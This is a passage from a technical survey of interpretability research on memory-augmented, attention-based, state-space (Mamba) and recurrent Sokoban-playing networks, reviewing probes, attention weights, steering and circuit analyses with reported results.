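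This gap matters for a stronger claim about planning by Graves and colleagues, that a DNC wrote its decision to memory before acting. In a block puzzle, they gave the DNC several goals, each a list of constraints such as "block 6 below 2", and only later signalled which goal to carry out. Just after the DNC had stored a goal, a decoder could predict its first move for that goal from the memory with 89 per cent accuracy, against 17 per cent for guessing from how common each move was. But the same memory rows also held information about the goal, and the decoder might have used that to work out a likely first move. A decoder trained directly on the constraints and the starting board would be a better baseline.

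Even a full account of one DNC may not apply to another trained on the same task. Shamshoum, Hodos and colleagues (2024), in *DNCs Require More Planning Steps*, trained DNCs to find shortest paths. They logged where each connection was stored, so they could plot the reads on the graph and watch the search during the planning steps, when no input arrives. A DNC trained with 10 planning steps worked only when given between about 5 and 15. One trained with as many steps as there were connections kept most of its accuracy when given extra steps, apparently because it finished the search and then held the answer. Shamshoum and colleagues conclude that the two had learned different algorithms.

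Shamshoum and colleagues also used the lookup formula to explain a failure. Graves and colleagues had reported that a trained DNC could use a larger memory without retraining, but increasing the memory from 200 rows to 1,000 reduced accuracy on the shortest-path task to almost zero. Shamshoum and colleagues suspected that the additional rows were taking up too much of the weight. In the 18-row example, another 1,000 irrelevant rows would reduce the correct row's share from 96 to 76 per cent. Multiplying every β by about 1.5 should sharpen the lookup again, and when they did this, the network could handle much larger graphs. They had correctly predicted the effect of changing an internal quantity, which they could not have done from a log alone.

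### Networks that bypass their memory

A DNC can also read from memory without using what it reads. Its output is a sum of two terms:

y = W_h h + W_r r

Here h is the controller's output and r contains the vectors just read. If the first term already puts the correct word 5 points ahead and the second adds 0.1, the memory hardly affects the answer, even though the log shows just as many reads.

Franke, Niehues and Waibel (2018), in *Robust and Scalable Differentiable Neural Computer for Question Answering*, trained DNCs on bAbI, a set of 20 kinds of simple question about short texts. With identical settings but different random starting weights, some runs learned the task and others did not. To measure the memory's influence, they compared answers computed from the memory's direct contribution alone with the full output. In the failed runs, the memory had almost no influence by this measure.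 However, the measure misses the memory's indirect influence through the controller, which also receives earlier reads and can pass them on through its output h.

Franke and colleagues suggest that the network learns to use the direct path first because it gives a clear signal while the memory's output is still noise. Their remedy, Bypass Dropout, sets a random 10 per cent of the controller's values on that path to zero at each training step. In a DNC without the record of write order, this reduced the average share of wrong answer words from 17.6 to 9.7 per cent. The share fell to 6.3 per cent when they also rescaled the network's internal signals.

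The log also became easier to read. Before the changes, the write gates showed no clear pattern. Afterwards, the network tended not to write articles and prepositions to memory, and the memory had the most influence when an answer was due. However, the dropout operates only during training, so the direct path is fully open when the network is in use. Modules can bypass a shared workspace in a similar way.

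### Turning logs into explanations

In *A Discussion about Explainable Inference on Sequential Data via Memory-Tracking*, La Rosa, Capobianco and Nardi (2021) describe a method that uses the log to rank parts of the input by importance. They first simplified the DNC so that each row would usually correspond to one input. The simplified network writes only to unused rows while any remain, which prevents blending. It doesn't feed its reads back into the controller or record write order. They also applied Bypass Dropout.

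The method records which input each memory row was written for, and which rows have the highest read weights at each step of the answer. It then scores each passage by counting how often the highest-weighted rows are ones written during that passage. La Rosa and colleagues tested it on the Story Cloze Test, in which a network reads four sentences and chooses between two endings. The simplified DNC chose correctly 72.1 per cent of the time, the same as an earlier LSTM system.

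To check the ranking, La Rosa and colleagues gave the network only one of the four sentences and recorded how often it still chose the same ending. On the test stories it did so 63.8 per cent of the time with the top-ranked sentence, 55.6 per cent with a random one and 53.6 per cent with the lowest-ranked, against a baseline of about 50 per cent for two endings. The ranking therefore contains some information, but they go too far when they describe the selected sentences as sufficient to reproduce the inference, because in 36 per cent of stories the top-ranked sentence alone led to a different choice.

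One example shows both the value of the method and its limits. In a story, a woman meets a boy in an online game, talks to him every day, falls in love and finally meets him. The network gave the happy ending 89 per cent. Changing the last sentence to say that they never met reduced this to 61 per cent. Also changing the third sentence to say that they never talked again reduced it to 37 per cent, which reversed the network's choice. These two sentences had the highest scores. But the second sentence, in which she meets the boy, received 21 per cent of the reads, and changing it to say that she played another game had no effect.

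The ranking also depends on how many reads the analyst counts. On the development stories, counting the ten strongest reads per step gave 73.3 per cent for the top sentence and 53.3 per cent for the bottom one. Counting every read above the median reversed the order, with 40.0 per cent for the top sentence and 48.9 per cent for the bottom one.

La Rosa's thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), adds a check on whether the ranking reflects what the network has learned. In an untrained network, the top and bottom sentences did about equally well (56 and 55 per cent), as they should if the ranking depends on training. La Rosa also reports that the method works less well for single words and sometimes gives the highest scores to punctuation at the end of a sentence. The controller mixes the inputs together before writing them to separate rows, so the row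 labelled "full stop" contains the LSTM's state at that point, which summarises much of the sentence before it.

La Rosa's later design for images, Memory Wrap, avoids this mixing by storing a separately processed example image in each row. But the final classifier also receives the new image directly, so it can still bypass the memory. In both designs, the log cannot show when this happens. For the simplified DNC, La Rosa suggests using gradients to measure how much the reads contribute to each answer.

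### Do attention weights explain outputs?

Memory-tracking assumes that rows with large read weights matter most to the answer. Researchers in natural language processing had long assumed the same about attention, and often highlighted the words with the largest weights as the reasons for a prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this assumption on LSTMs that read a text in both directions and then take an attention-weighted average of their hidden states.

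If attention weights explain the output, they should agree with other measures of importance. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention weights and gradients was only 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. In a simpler network that processed each word separately, it was about 0.65. Different weights should also give different outputs. For one negative review, Jain and Wallace found weights that moved the emphasis from "waste" to "was" and left the prediction at 0.01. They searched systematically for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output only slightly, and the difference they found was often close to the maximum possible. Among the exceptions were hospital notes of patients with diabetes, where a few words revealed the diagnosis and moving attention off them changed the prediction.

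A likely reason is the mixing that also affects memory-tracking. Suppose the hidden states at three words contribute −4.1, −4.0 and −3.9 to the score, because each already reflects the whole review. Any weighted average of them is then about −4. If the words were processed separately and contributed −12, 0 and 0, the score would depend heavily on the weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the parts of the network that compute them, which are trained together with everything else, and then shuffled or optimised the weights separately for every text. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation need not be the only possible one. Some of the tasks hardly needed attention. With equal weights on all words, the score for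 telling business news from world news fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so finding other weights that work there proves little.

They then trained whole networks to make the same predictions while attending to different words. This worked, but the weights differed less from the originals than those Jain and Wallace had found. To test whether the weights carried useful information, they used the weights to guide a simple model that processes each word in isolation. The table gives this model's F1 scores, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect.

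| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| LSTM trained to attend elsewhere | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped most on three of the four tasks and came within 0.001 of the best on the other, so they are not arbitrary. This shows that they pick out words relevant to the task, but not that the LSTM's own answer depended on those words. Jain and Wallace's evidence is stronger on that second question. If shuffling the weights leaves the output unchanged, a map of the weights doesn't explain what caused the output, however sensible the highlighted words look.

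Different attention weights can give the same output, so *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes removing the part of the weights that has no effect on it. Suppose three words have the values 1, 2 and 3. Weights of (0, 1, 0) and (½, 0, ½) both give an average of 2. Their difference is a multiple of (1, −2, 1), which changes neither the average nor the sum of the weights. Removing that component from each leaves (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) in both cases. The result is unique, but it no longer shows that one network put all its weight on the second word and the other put none there. The method also doesn't separate information from several words that may already be mixed in each value.

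The dispute has not produced a general rule for when attention weights explain an output. In current work on transformers, part of the question is now where the weights come from. Barez and colleagues noted in 2026 that feature graphs with a fixed attention pattern do not explain this. In the DNC, answering that question means examining the controller, whose hidden state produces the keys and does not appear in the memory log.

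## Mamba and the difficulty of tracing a compressed state

Mamba, a design for language models that Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, is a state-space model, a kind of recurrent network whose update is linear in its state. It compresses all the text it has processed into a state of fixed size. Long texts therefore take less memory and computation to process than they do in a transformer, whose key-value cache grows with every word. But an analyst can find the entry for a particular earlier word in that cache, or list the rows of a DNC's memory, and Mamba's state has no such entries or rows.

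### How the state mixes its inputs

Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, write the update in each layer as

hₜ = Āₜ hₜ₋₁ + B̄ₜ xₜ,  yₜ = Cₜ hₜ

with Āₜ = exp(Δₜ A) and B̄ₜ = Δₜ Bₜ

Here x is the layer's input at the current word, h is the state and y is the output. Training fixes A, whose entries are negative, but the layer computes new values of Δ, B and C from each word's vector. Δ is the selection gate. When it is large, exp(ΔA) is close to zero, so the layer discards most of the old state and the new state depends mainly on the new word. When it is small, the layer keeps most of the old state and the new word adds little.

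Suppose the state is a single number that starts at 0, A is −1, and each of two words sets Δ to 0.69 and B to 1.45. Then Ā is about 0.5 and B̄ is about 1. Inputs of 4 and then 1 take the state to 4 and then to 0.5 × 4 + 1 = 3. Inputs of 2 and then 2 take it to 2 and then to 0.5 × 2 + 2 = 3. It is therefore impossible to determine from the final state which pair of inputs produced it, whereas a cache would hold both inputs separately.

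A second number that keeps only a quarter of its old value would end at 2 in the first case and 2.5 in the second, and the two numbers together would identify both inputs. Real models have many such numbers with different rates of decay, so they lose less information than this example suggests. But the count of these numbers stays fixed however long the text gets. Even when the information survives, working out what an early word contributed requires the gate values at every later word.

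Hybrid models place some attention layers among the Mamba layers. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, for example, combines Mamba-2 layers with attention layers and mixture-of-experts layers, which send each word to a few of many sub-networks. The Mamba layers keep a running summary that takes little compute to update, and the attention layers can still look up individual words. An analyst has to search both, because a fact missing from one may be in the other.

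### Implicit attention and relevance

Barez and colleagues list transfer beyond transformers among the field's open problems. Some methods do carry over, because for any given text the gate values are just numbers and the update is linear. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, unrolled the update and found that each output is a weighted sum of the inputs so far. The weight of input j in output i is

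αᵢⱼ = Cᵢ (Āⱼ₊₁ ⋯ Āᵢ) B̄ⱼ

In the example, if C is 1, the first input has a weight of 0.5 in the second output, and the second input has a weight of 1. Weights like these form a matrix similar to a transformer's attention pattern. Mamba has about a thousand times as many of these matrices as a transformer, so Ali and colleagues average over them.

They tested the result on image classifiers, ranking the pixels by importance and blacking them out in order. If the ranking is good, accuracy falls quickly when the most important pixels are blacked out first and slowly when they are blacked out last. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

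| Source of the ranking | Mamba, most important first | Transformer, most important first | Mamba, least important first | Transformer, least important first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 17.3 | 20.7 | 34.0 | 40.8 |
| Attention multiplied through the layers | 18.8 | 20.6 | 41.9 | 43.5 |
| Attention combined with gradients | 16.6 | 15.4 | 39.6 | 48.1 |

For Mamba, the order of removal makes a difference of 17 to 23 points, so the rankings contain information. The comparison with the transformer is less informative, since Ali and colleagues suspect that Mamba is more sensitive to blacked-out patches. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024) extends the approach to two other recurrent designs, RWKV and Griffin. The dispute over whether attention weights are explanations also applies to these matrices, and the matrices leave out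 how the model computed its gates.

Relevance propagation passes the output score back through the layers and divides it among the inputs, in shares that should add up to the score. With gates, they may not. If a gate multiplies a signal of 3 by 2, the output is 6, but multiplying each factor by its gradient assigns 6 to the signal and 6 to the gate, for a total of 12. MambaLRP, a method published by Farnoush Rezaei Jafari and colleagues in 2024, halves both shares. Within the selective update, it treats Δ, B and C as constants, so all the relevance goes to the input x. The shares then add up, but a word that mattered because it changed Δ gets no relevance for that effect.

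Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, compared MambaLRP's maps for an image model with records of where people looked. On natural images the two covered nearly the same regions, but their intensities were almost uncorrelated. The comparison measures agreement with people, so a map could be faithful to the model's computation and still score badly.

### Reading and steering the state

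Vocabulary projection also transfers and can be applied directly to the recurrent state. In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wang and Reid (2026) measured how small changes in the state affect the model's final layer, averaged the result over 1,000 texts, and used the average to translate states into scores for output words. They checked how highly these scores ranked concepts that the model needed but the prompt never named.

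One prompt requires Mamba-2 to work out what lies north of the US state that contains the Space Needle. In one layer's compressed state, "Seattle" ranked first from the word "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the running sum that passes from layer to layer, "Seattle" dropped out of the top 100 while the model read "its northern border", then returned at the last word. The table gives Mamba-2's scores on several kinds of prompt. A score of 1 means that the needed concept always ranked first.

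| Kind of prompt | Running sum | Recurrent state | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in several steps | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 |
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| Correcting typos | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 |
| Word association | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 |

An analyst who reads only the running sum, as analysts usually do with transformers, therefore misses a lot. The state doesn't hold everything in readable form either. For a question about the month whose birthstone is emerald, "May" appeared in the running sum but never in the state's top 100. In Nemotron, Wang and Reid read the state and the running sum but not the attention cache.

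Steering gave more mixed results. Wang and Reid shifted the model's internal states from the direction for one word towards the direction for another. This worked on 333 of 335 trials in Mamba-2 and all 621 in Nemotron when the model only had to name the concept, but it worked much less well when the model had to use the concept. Changing an implied "Brazil" to "Mexico" should change the answer about its language to "Spanish", but the models often output the edited concept itself. In Mamba-3, editing the state alone produced the right new answer on 16 of 90 trials, and editing the state and the running sum together never did. Finding a direction that raises a word's score is therefore much easier than finding the variable that later steps use.

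### Facts, subspaces and dictionaries

In 2024, Arnab Sen Sharma, David Atkinson and David Bau adapted ROME, a method for editing facts in transformers, to Mamba. ROME locates the layers where a transformer recalls a fact and changes the fact by rewriting a weight matrix there. They traced factual associations in Mamba to the middle layers.

In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) claim more specifically that Mamba routes information through a small number of dominant subspaces. They looked for parts of the state that vary strongly with the input and whose removal hurts prediction. Multiplying these parts by 5 or 2 in a suspected bottleneck layer improved results by an average of 8.27 per cent across seven models and six benchmarks, without tuning for each task. Disturbing them damaged factual recall. On prompts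 about capital cities, perplexity, which rises as the correct answer becomes less probable, went from 40 to 231. Across nine kinds of fact, perplexity roughly tripled on average, while in a transformer of similar size it fell for seven of the nine.

The improvement is useful, but the evidence for a small number of subspaces is weak. In the smallest Mamba model, the selection procedure kept 668 of 768 candidates, or 87 per cent. Amplifying that many is close to amplifying the whole layer, so the result supports the claim that the layer matters but gives little evidence of where in the layer the information is. Mohan and colleagues also trained a modified Mamba that did better on long texts, but it combined seven changes, so the gain can't be credited to removing the bottleneck.

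Sparse autoencoders have produced an even more striking figure, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on a small Mamba model and compared its 12,288 features with those of a small transformer over 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words). They report that 99.98 per cent of Mamba's features align with a transformer feature. They count two features as aligned if both fire on more than 35 per cent of the tokens on which at least one fires. Two unrelated features that each fired on 52 per cent of tokens would pass by chance. Nagaraj and colleagues set the threshold after seeing that all the scores lay between 0.23 and 0.41, and they leave a random baseline to future work. They also took the features from the running sum, so the comparison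 doesn't describe the recurrent state.

### Why Mamba loses a phone number

Mamba is worse than transformers at retrieving details from long texts, and the usual explanation is that its state fills up. Yarden and colleagues tested this by asking the model to look up a person's number in a phone book, giving the name before the phone book. The model then had to keep only one number, so capacity should not have been a problem, but accuracy still fell as the phone book grew. In an 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model, putting the word "target" before the right entry more than doubled accuracy on long phone books.

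They traced the difference to the selection gates. When they ran the model on the unmarked phone book but copied in the gate values from the marked one at only the number's ten digits, accuracy rose nearly to the marked level. The reverse swap lowered it to the unmarked level. Multiplying the gates at those digits by a constant brought accuracy close to perfect.

Without the marker, the gates were wrong because information about an entry's relevance reached them too late. A gate depends only on the current word's vector in its own layer, so it can respond to relevance only after earlier layers have added that information to the vector. Probes could detect the relevance of a marked entry after one or two layers, but that of an unmarked entry only after nearly ten. The gates responded several layers later still, after some of the layers most important for storing the number. The evidence for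 the delay comes from probes, while interventions in both directions support the role of the gates. Together they explain a failure of the compressed state without decoding the whole state, which was possible because the question was narrow and the two versions of the task differed by one word.

### The state sink

The gates can also be misleading. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) studied the "state sink", the tendency of Δ to be unusually large at boundary tokens such as a newline or the marker that starts a text. Transformers have a counterpart, the attention sink, in which the first token gets disproportionate attention. In the original Mamba, every channel has its own Δ, but in Mamba-2 a group of channels, called a head, shares one.

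To find the heads responsible, Jiang and Zhang measured how far each head's Δ signal rose on four classes of token. They labelled a head a specialist if the rise passed a threshold for the start marker and for no other class. In the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2, 254 heads qualified, about 5 per cent of the total. The researchers then intervened on these heads at several points, replacing their output gates with zero, one or an average value, setting their inputs to zero, and zeroing or replacing the part of Δ that depends on the current word. They measured how much each intervention raised the model's loss on the first eight tokens of a text and on newlines, and compared this with the effect of the same intervention on random sets of heads. Loss is measured in nats, and a rise of one nat divides the probability of the correct token by about 2.7.

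Silencing the specialists cut success at retrieving a planted fact from 30 out of 30 to none, while silencing equally many other heads with strong Δ signals left retrieval intact. By ordinary standards this would be enough to call the specialists the circuit for the state sink. Jiang and Zhang then chose a second set of the same size by taking the heads with the highest activation. It shared only 13 heads with the first set in the larger model and 11 in a smaller one.

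| Heads silenced | 1.3B model, start of text | 1.3B model, newlines | 2.7B model, start of text | 2.7B model, newlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.81 | 1.76 | 1.70 | 6.79 |
| Second set | 3.22 | 8.24 | 2.40 | 7.34 |
| First set without the shared heads | −1.11 | −1.29 | 0.82 | 6.58 |
| Second set without the shared heads | 2.01 | 3.53 | −0.16 | 1.68 |

The figures show damage in nats beyond that of random heads, so a negative number means less damage than random. The second set did more damage than the first in every column. In each column, at least one set still did clear damage without the few heads they share, so the shared heads don't account for all of the damage. Jiang and Zhang therefore refer to *a* circuit rather than *the* circuit.

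Jiang and Zhang had chosen the specialist heads by their Δ signal, so it was also surprising that changing this signal moved the loss by at most 0.16 nats, compared with 1.5 to 7.3 for silencing the same heads' output. This is compatible with the findings of Yarden and colleagues, who changed the gates at the digits the model had to store, whereas Jiang and Zhang changed them in heads that respond to boundaries. In Mamba-2, their intervention also left a learned constant part of Δ in place. The same kind of gate can control the result in one task and have little effect in another.

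However, the two sets of heads need not be rival explanations. Removing either set damages the model, and because the sets barely overlap, neither can be the whole circuit. Both could belong to one larger circuit, just as a car needs both its battery and its fuel pump to run. Showing that incompatible explanations can each be complete requires a network small enough to search exhaustively.

### Several explanations that pass the same tests

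Méloux, Portet and colleagues did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) with networks that compute simple logical functions. One of these is XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is true. A network can compute XOR in several ways. It can compute "A or B" and "A and B", and answer yes if only the first is true. Or it can compute "A but not B" and "B but not A", and answer yes if either is true. Both methods always give the same answer through different intermediate steps.

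Méloux and colleagues took a network with two hidden layers of three units each and listed every subnetwork that computes XOR perfectly by itself. There were 85, and the units in each could be read as logic gates in an average of 536 consistent ways. They then started from two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places where interchange interventions perfectly matched each algorithm's predictions. They found 159, including some for both algorithms. So neither the algorithm nor its location was unique, even under the causal test that the parity network passed.

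As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training one network on more functions, up to about four, reduced the number. This gives some hope for language models, which have to learn many tasks. But the final layers of a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones still contained 3,209 valid circuits.

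The best reply is that these counts are correct but don't matter. If two explanations both predict the effect of every change to the network's internal states, either can be used to predict and control the network. Physicists likewise use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which treat different quantities as fundamental but give identical predictions. If the two explanations disagree about the effect of some change, researchers can make that change and reject the explanation that predicted it wrongly. Unlike most scientists, people who study neural networks can make almost any change they can describe.

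This is a good reply to the demand for one true explanation, but most published explanations don't meet the standard it sets. Analysts test only some interventions, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that they don't know in advance which ones will distinguish the candidate explanations. Explanations that agree on every test so far may still diverge on new inputs, where someone relying on them for safety would need them. Rival circuits also may not describe the same mechanism. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested circuits that came from different but defensible choices of analysis and found that they were not functionally interchangeable.

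Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't always help, since Méloux and colleagues found that several could be equally simple. Small recurrent networks avoid this problem when a finite automaton can produce their behaviour, because the smallest such automaton is unique apart from the names of its states. For parity, it is a two-state machine. This uniqueness settles which algorithm is simplest, though its location in the network may still be ambiguous. There is no such guarantee for circuits of logic gates or sets of heads in Mamba-2.

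## A Sokoban-playing network whose plans were read from its memory

Mamba's state has no place reserved for any particular word. Researchers have explained much more of a network whose state has the same layout as the board of the game it plays. The game is Sokoban, in which a player walks around a grid of floor and walls and must push every box onto a target. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The standard research levels have four boxes on a 10 × 10 grid with walls around the edge.

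A program that plans usually contains a model of the rules and a procedure for searching through future moves. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) asked whether a network could learn to plan without either. They trained one by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for putting boxes on targets and finishing levels and penalizing it slightly for every step.

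### The DRC network

The deep repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) keeps its hidden state in grids the size of the board, called channels. The version that later studies examined most closely, DRC(3,3), has three recurrent layers with 32 channels each, so each square has 96 hidden-state values. Each layer is a convolutional LSTM. The new values on a square depend on the old values on that square and its eight neighbours, and the same weights apply everywhere on the board.

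Before each move, the network runs through all three layers three times. Each of these internal passes is a tick, and at every tick the first layer also receives the last layer's output from the tick before. Nine layer updates therefore precede each move, and the state then carries over to the next one. Within a layer, the update at tick n is:

cₙ = fₙ ⊙ cₙ₋₁ + iₙ ⊙ jₙ,  hₙ = oₙ ⊙ tanh(cₙ)

Here ⊙ multiplies matching entries, h is the layer's output and c is its internal store. The layer computes each of the gates f, i, j and o by adding up convolutions of the current board, the previous layer's output and its own previous h, then squashing the sum. A pooled summary of the whole grid lets some information travel faster than one square per update. After the last tick, a block of ordinary layers turns the state into a choice of up, down, left or right.

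After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99 per cent of the standard test levels. A version with ordinary LSTMs, whose state has no spatial layout, solved 74 per cent.

### Why extra time suggested planning

Guez and colleagues then made trained networks wait up to ten steps at the start of a level. The DRC networks solved about 5 per cent more of the medium-difficulty levels, while an ordinary LSTM did no better. The board doesn't change during the wait, so the benefit must come from more computation on the same information. This is consistent with the network improving a plan, but the evidence is only behavioural. A network that didn't plan might also do better after a wait if it needed a few steps to form a stable representation of the board.

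Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC(3,3) and studied how waiting helped it. Six waiting steps raised its success rate on medium levels from 76.6 to 81.3 per cent. On the levels it solved only with the wait, it put its first box on a target about four steps too early when it did not wait.

Taufeeque and colleagues also noticed that the agent sometimes walks in a small loop without touching a box, usually near the start of a level, even though each step reduces its reward. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps removed about three quarters of the early loops. When they replaced a loop with a wait of the same length, at least the agent's next 30 moves stayed the same in at least 60 per cent of levels. Most loops therefore seem to serve as waiting time.

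### What the probes found

At about the same time, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan itself. They trained linear probes to predict, for every square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction, and whether the agent would later step onto it and from which side. A probe that used only one layer's 32 numbers for a square did far better than a probe on the picture of the board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares hardly helped, which suggests that the network stores its plans for a square at that square.

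The probes' outputs, drawn as arrows on the board, formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew tick by tick, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Sometimes a route ran into an obstacle and a longer one replaced it. This resembles bidirectional search, a standard planning method that works from both ends until the paths meet, but at this stage Bush and colleagues were basing the comparison on examples they had inspected by eye.

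To test whether the network uses this information, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, and added the probes' direction vectors to the network's state to favour the long one. Edits to the last layer made the agent walk the long way in 98.8 per cent of levels and push a box the long way in 80.6 per cent. Random vectors of similar size had the same effect in 27.8 per cent of levels for walking and 4.1 per cent for pushing a box.

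Taufeeque and colleagues used similar probes in their 2024 study but tested them on difficult benchmark levels. The box probe predicted at least 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps in advance. Using probes to control the network's moves worked much less consistently than using them to predict those moves.

| Probe | Prediction score (F1, out of 100) | Edits that produced the chosen direction | Positions where some other direction worked |
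|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent direction | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |

The last column accounts for pushes that would trap the box, where the network often kept to its own move. Even with this adjustment, the agent probe was much better at prediction than at control. Success rates in the hand-built levels may have been high partly because both routes were workable and Bush and colleagues edited several squares at once. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only one square and suspected that the plan on the other squares still contradicted the edit.

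### From probes to channels

The probes had put weight both on channels that hold the plan and on channels that merely correlate with future moves. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, stopped using probes and displayed each of the 96 channels as an image of the board. Many channels are offset from the board by a square or so. After correcting for this, the researchers could read most of the channels directly. In a "box right" channel, for example, a strong value on a square means that the agent will later push a box to the right from there.

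| Group | Number of channels | What the channels hold |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Future pushes in one direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | Future steps in one direction |
| Combined paths | 29 | Movements in two or more directions |
| Next action | 8 | The next move, at the agent's square or across the board |
| Objects | 8 | Mostly targets, with some boxes and the agent |
| Unlabelled | 21 | No clear pattern |

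The first three rows make up the 59 path channels. Some cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves ten to fifty steps away. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel holds the later push until the agent has made the earlier one. The value then appears in a short-term channel. The weights show that the short-term channel for the earlier push keeps a gate closed until that push is over. Information also moved between units in some of the small networks that Hintze and colleagues studied, but here the analysts could see where it went and why.

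To test the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what chosen channels had carried over from the past and let the network recompute their values from the board and the remaining channels. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6 per cent. Doing it to the 37 other channels cut the rate by 10.5 per cent, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference. The network still solved many levels without its stored paths, presumably because it could rebuild part of a plan at every move.

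They also edited channels to change the agent's next action. The table compares these edits with the best results for the 2024 probes.

| What the researchers edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels that cover the whole board | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels together | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Box-direction probe | 82.5% |
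| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Agent-direction probe | 20.7% |

The near-perfect scores at the top are the weakest evidence about planning, because those channels are the last step before the output. For boxes, the channels beat the probe by less than four points, and each figure is uncertain by more than two points. The improvement is clear for the agent's movements, but the score there is still only 53.2 per cent, partly because the test included pushes and these channels affect the action only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

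More importantly, the channels make the weights readable. Once we know which kind of planned move each of two channels represents, the 3 × 3 block of weights between them, called a kernel, describes how one kind of planned move affects the other on every square of the board.

### The algorithm in the weights

Before reading the kernels, Taufeeque and colleagues simplified the update. Replacing the old contents of c with their average at the start of each move reduced performance by about 21 per cent, and doing the same to the gate f reduced it by less than 3 per cent. Doing the same to h, or to any gate other than f, left the network unable to solve any level. Most of what the network carries forward therefore passes through h, so the analysis concentrates on h.

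Paths start at the objects on the board. The two layers that encode the picture have no nonlinearity, so multiplying their weights into those of a gate, A = W_gate W₂ W₁, gives a single 9 × 9 kernel from the picture to a channel. These kernels place short stretches of path in front of boxes and the agent, and behind targets.

Other kernels, which Taufeeque and colleagues call plan-extension kernels, lengthen the stretches. In the box-right channel, a forward kernel copies a strong value one square to the right, where the box will be after the push. A backward kernel copies it one square to the left, because a box that arrives from the left must have started there. Together they encode the part of the game's rules that determines where each push leaves a box. The kernels that connect different directions let a path turn, but they are weaker, so a path usually continues straight until something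 stops it.

Walls and other obstacles produce negative values in the path channels, and these values stop a path from growing through the obstacles. The extension kernels copy negative values as well as positive ones, so when a path hits a wall, the negative value spreads back along the path and erases its last stretch.

In one 20 × 20 level, a path growing back from the target went straight on at a fork, turned, and ended at a wall. Negative values then spread back from the wall towards the fork, erasing that branch, and the other branch replaced it and met the path coming from the box. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the values at the wall positive, the erasing stopped and the network planned a route through the wall. They repeated this test on 512 levels, in cases where a planned step had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the weakening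 in 85.1 per cent of cases in long-term channels but only 48.9 per cent in short-term ones. Competition between directions also produces negative values in the short-term channels, which may explain the lower figure.

The network decides between routes through competition among its short-term direction channels. On any one square, each channel strengthens itself and weakens the others. To illustrate, suppose every update sets each of two directions to twice its own value minus the other's, within limits of 0 and 1. Values of 0.52 and 0.48 become 0.56 and 0.44, then 0.68 and 0.32, and then 1 and 0, so three updates turn a small lead into a clear decision.

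### One small level

If a box's target is some squares below and to the right, with nothing in the way, the agent can push the box down and then right, or right and then down, and both routes are equally long. By the second tick of the first move, the channels contain pieces of both routes, and the values for "down" and "right" at the box's square are similar. The extension kernels lengthen the pieces from both ends and around the corners.

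By the last tick of the second move, "down" has beaten "right" at the box's square. The level does not favour "down", but the "down" channels happen to strengthen themselves slightly more than the "right" channels do, which breaks the tie. In a level of this kind, both routes stayed active when Taufeeque and colleagues removed the kernels that link box-down with box-right.

The network then turns the plan into a move. The agent must stand above a box to push it down, so one kernel copies the box-down path into an agent-down channel, shifted one square up. The next-action channels pick out the value at the agent's square, spread it over the grid, and pass it to the final block.

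If this account is right, the network should choose shorter routes only because they connect sooner, since no channel appears to measure a route's length. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by starting the network with two partly built routes in its state, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each route was missing two squares, the network chose the longer one, which reached the target with a stronger value. When the long route was missing three squares and the short one was missing two, it chose the short route.

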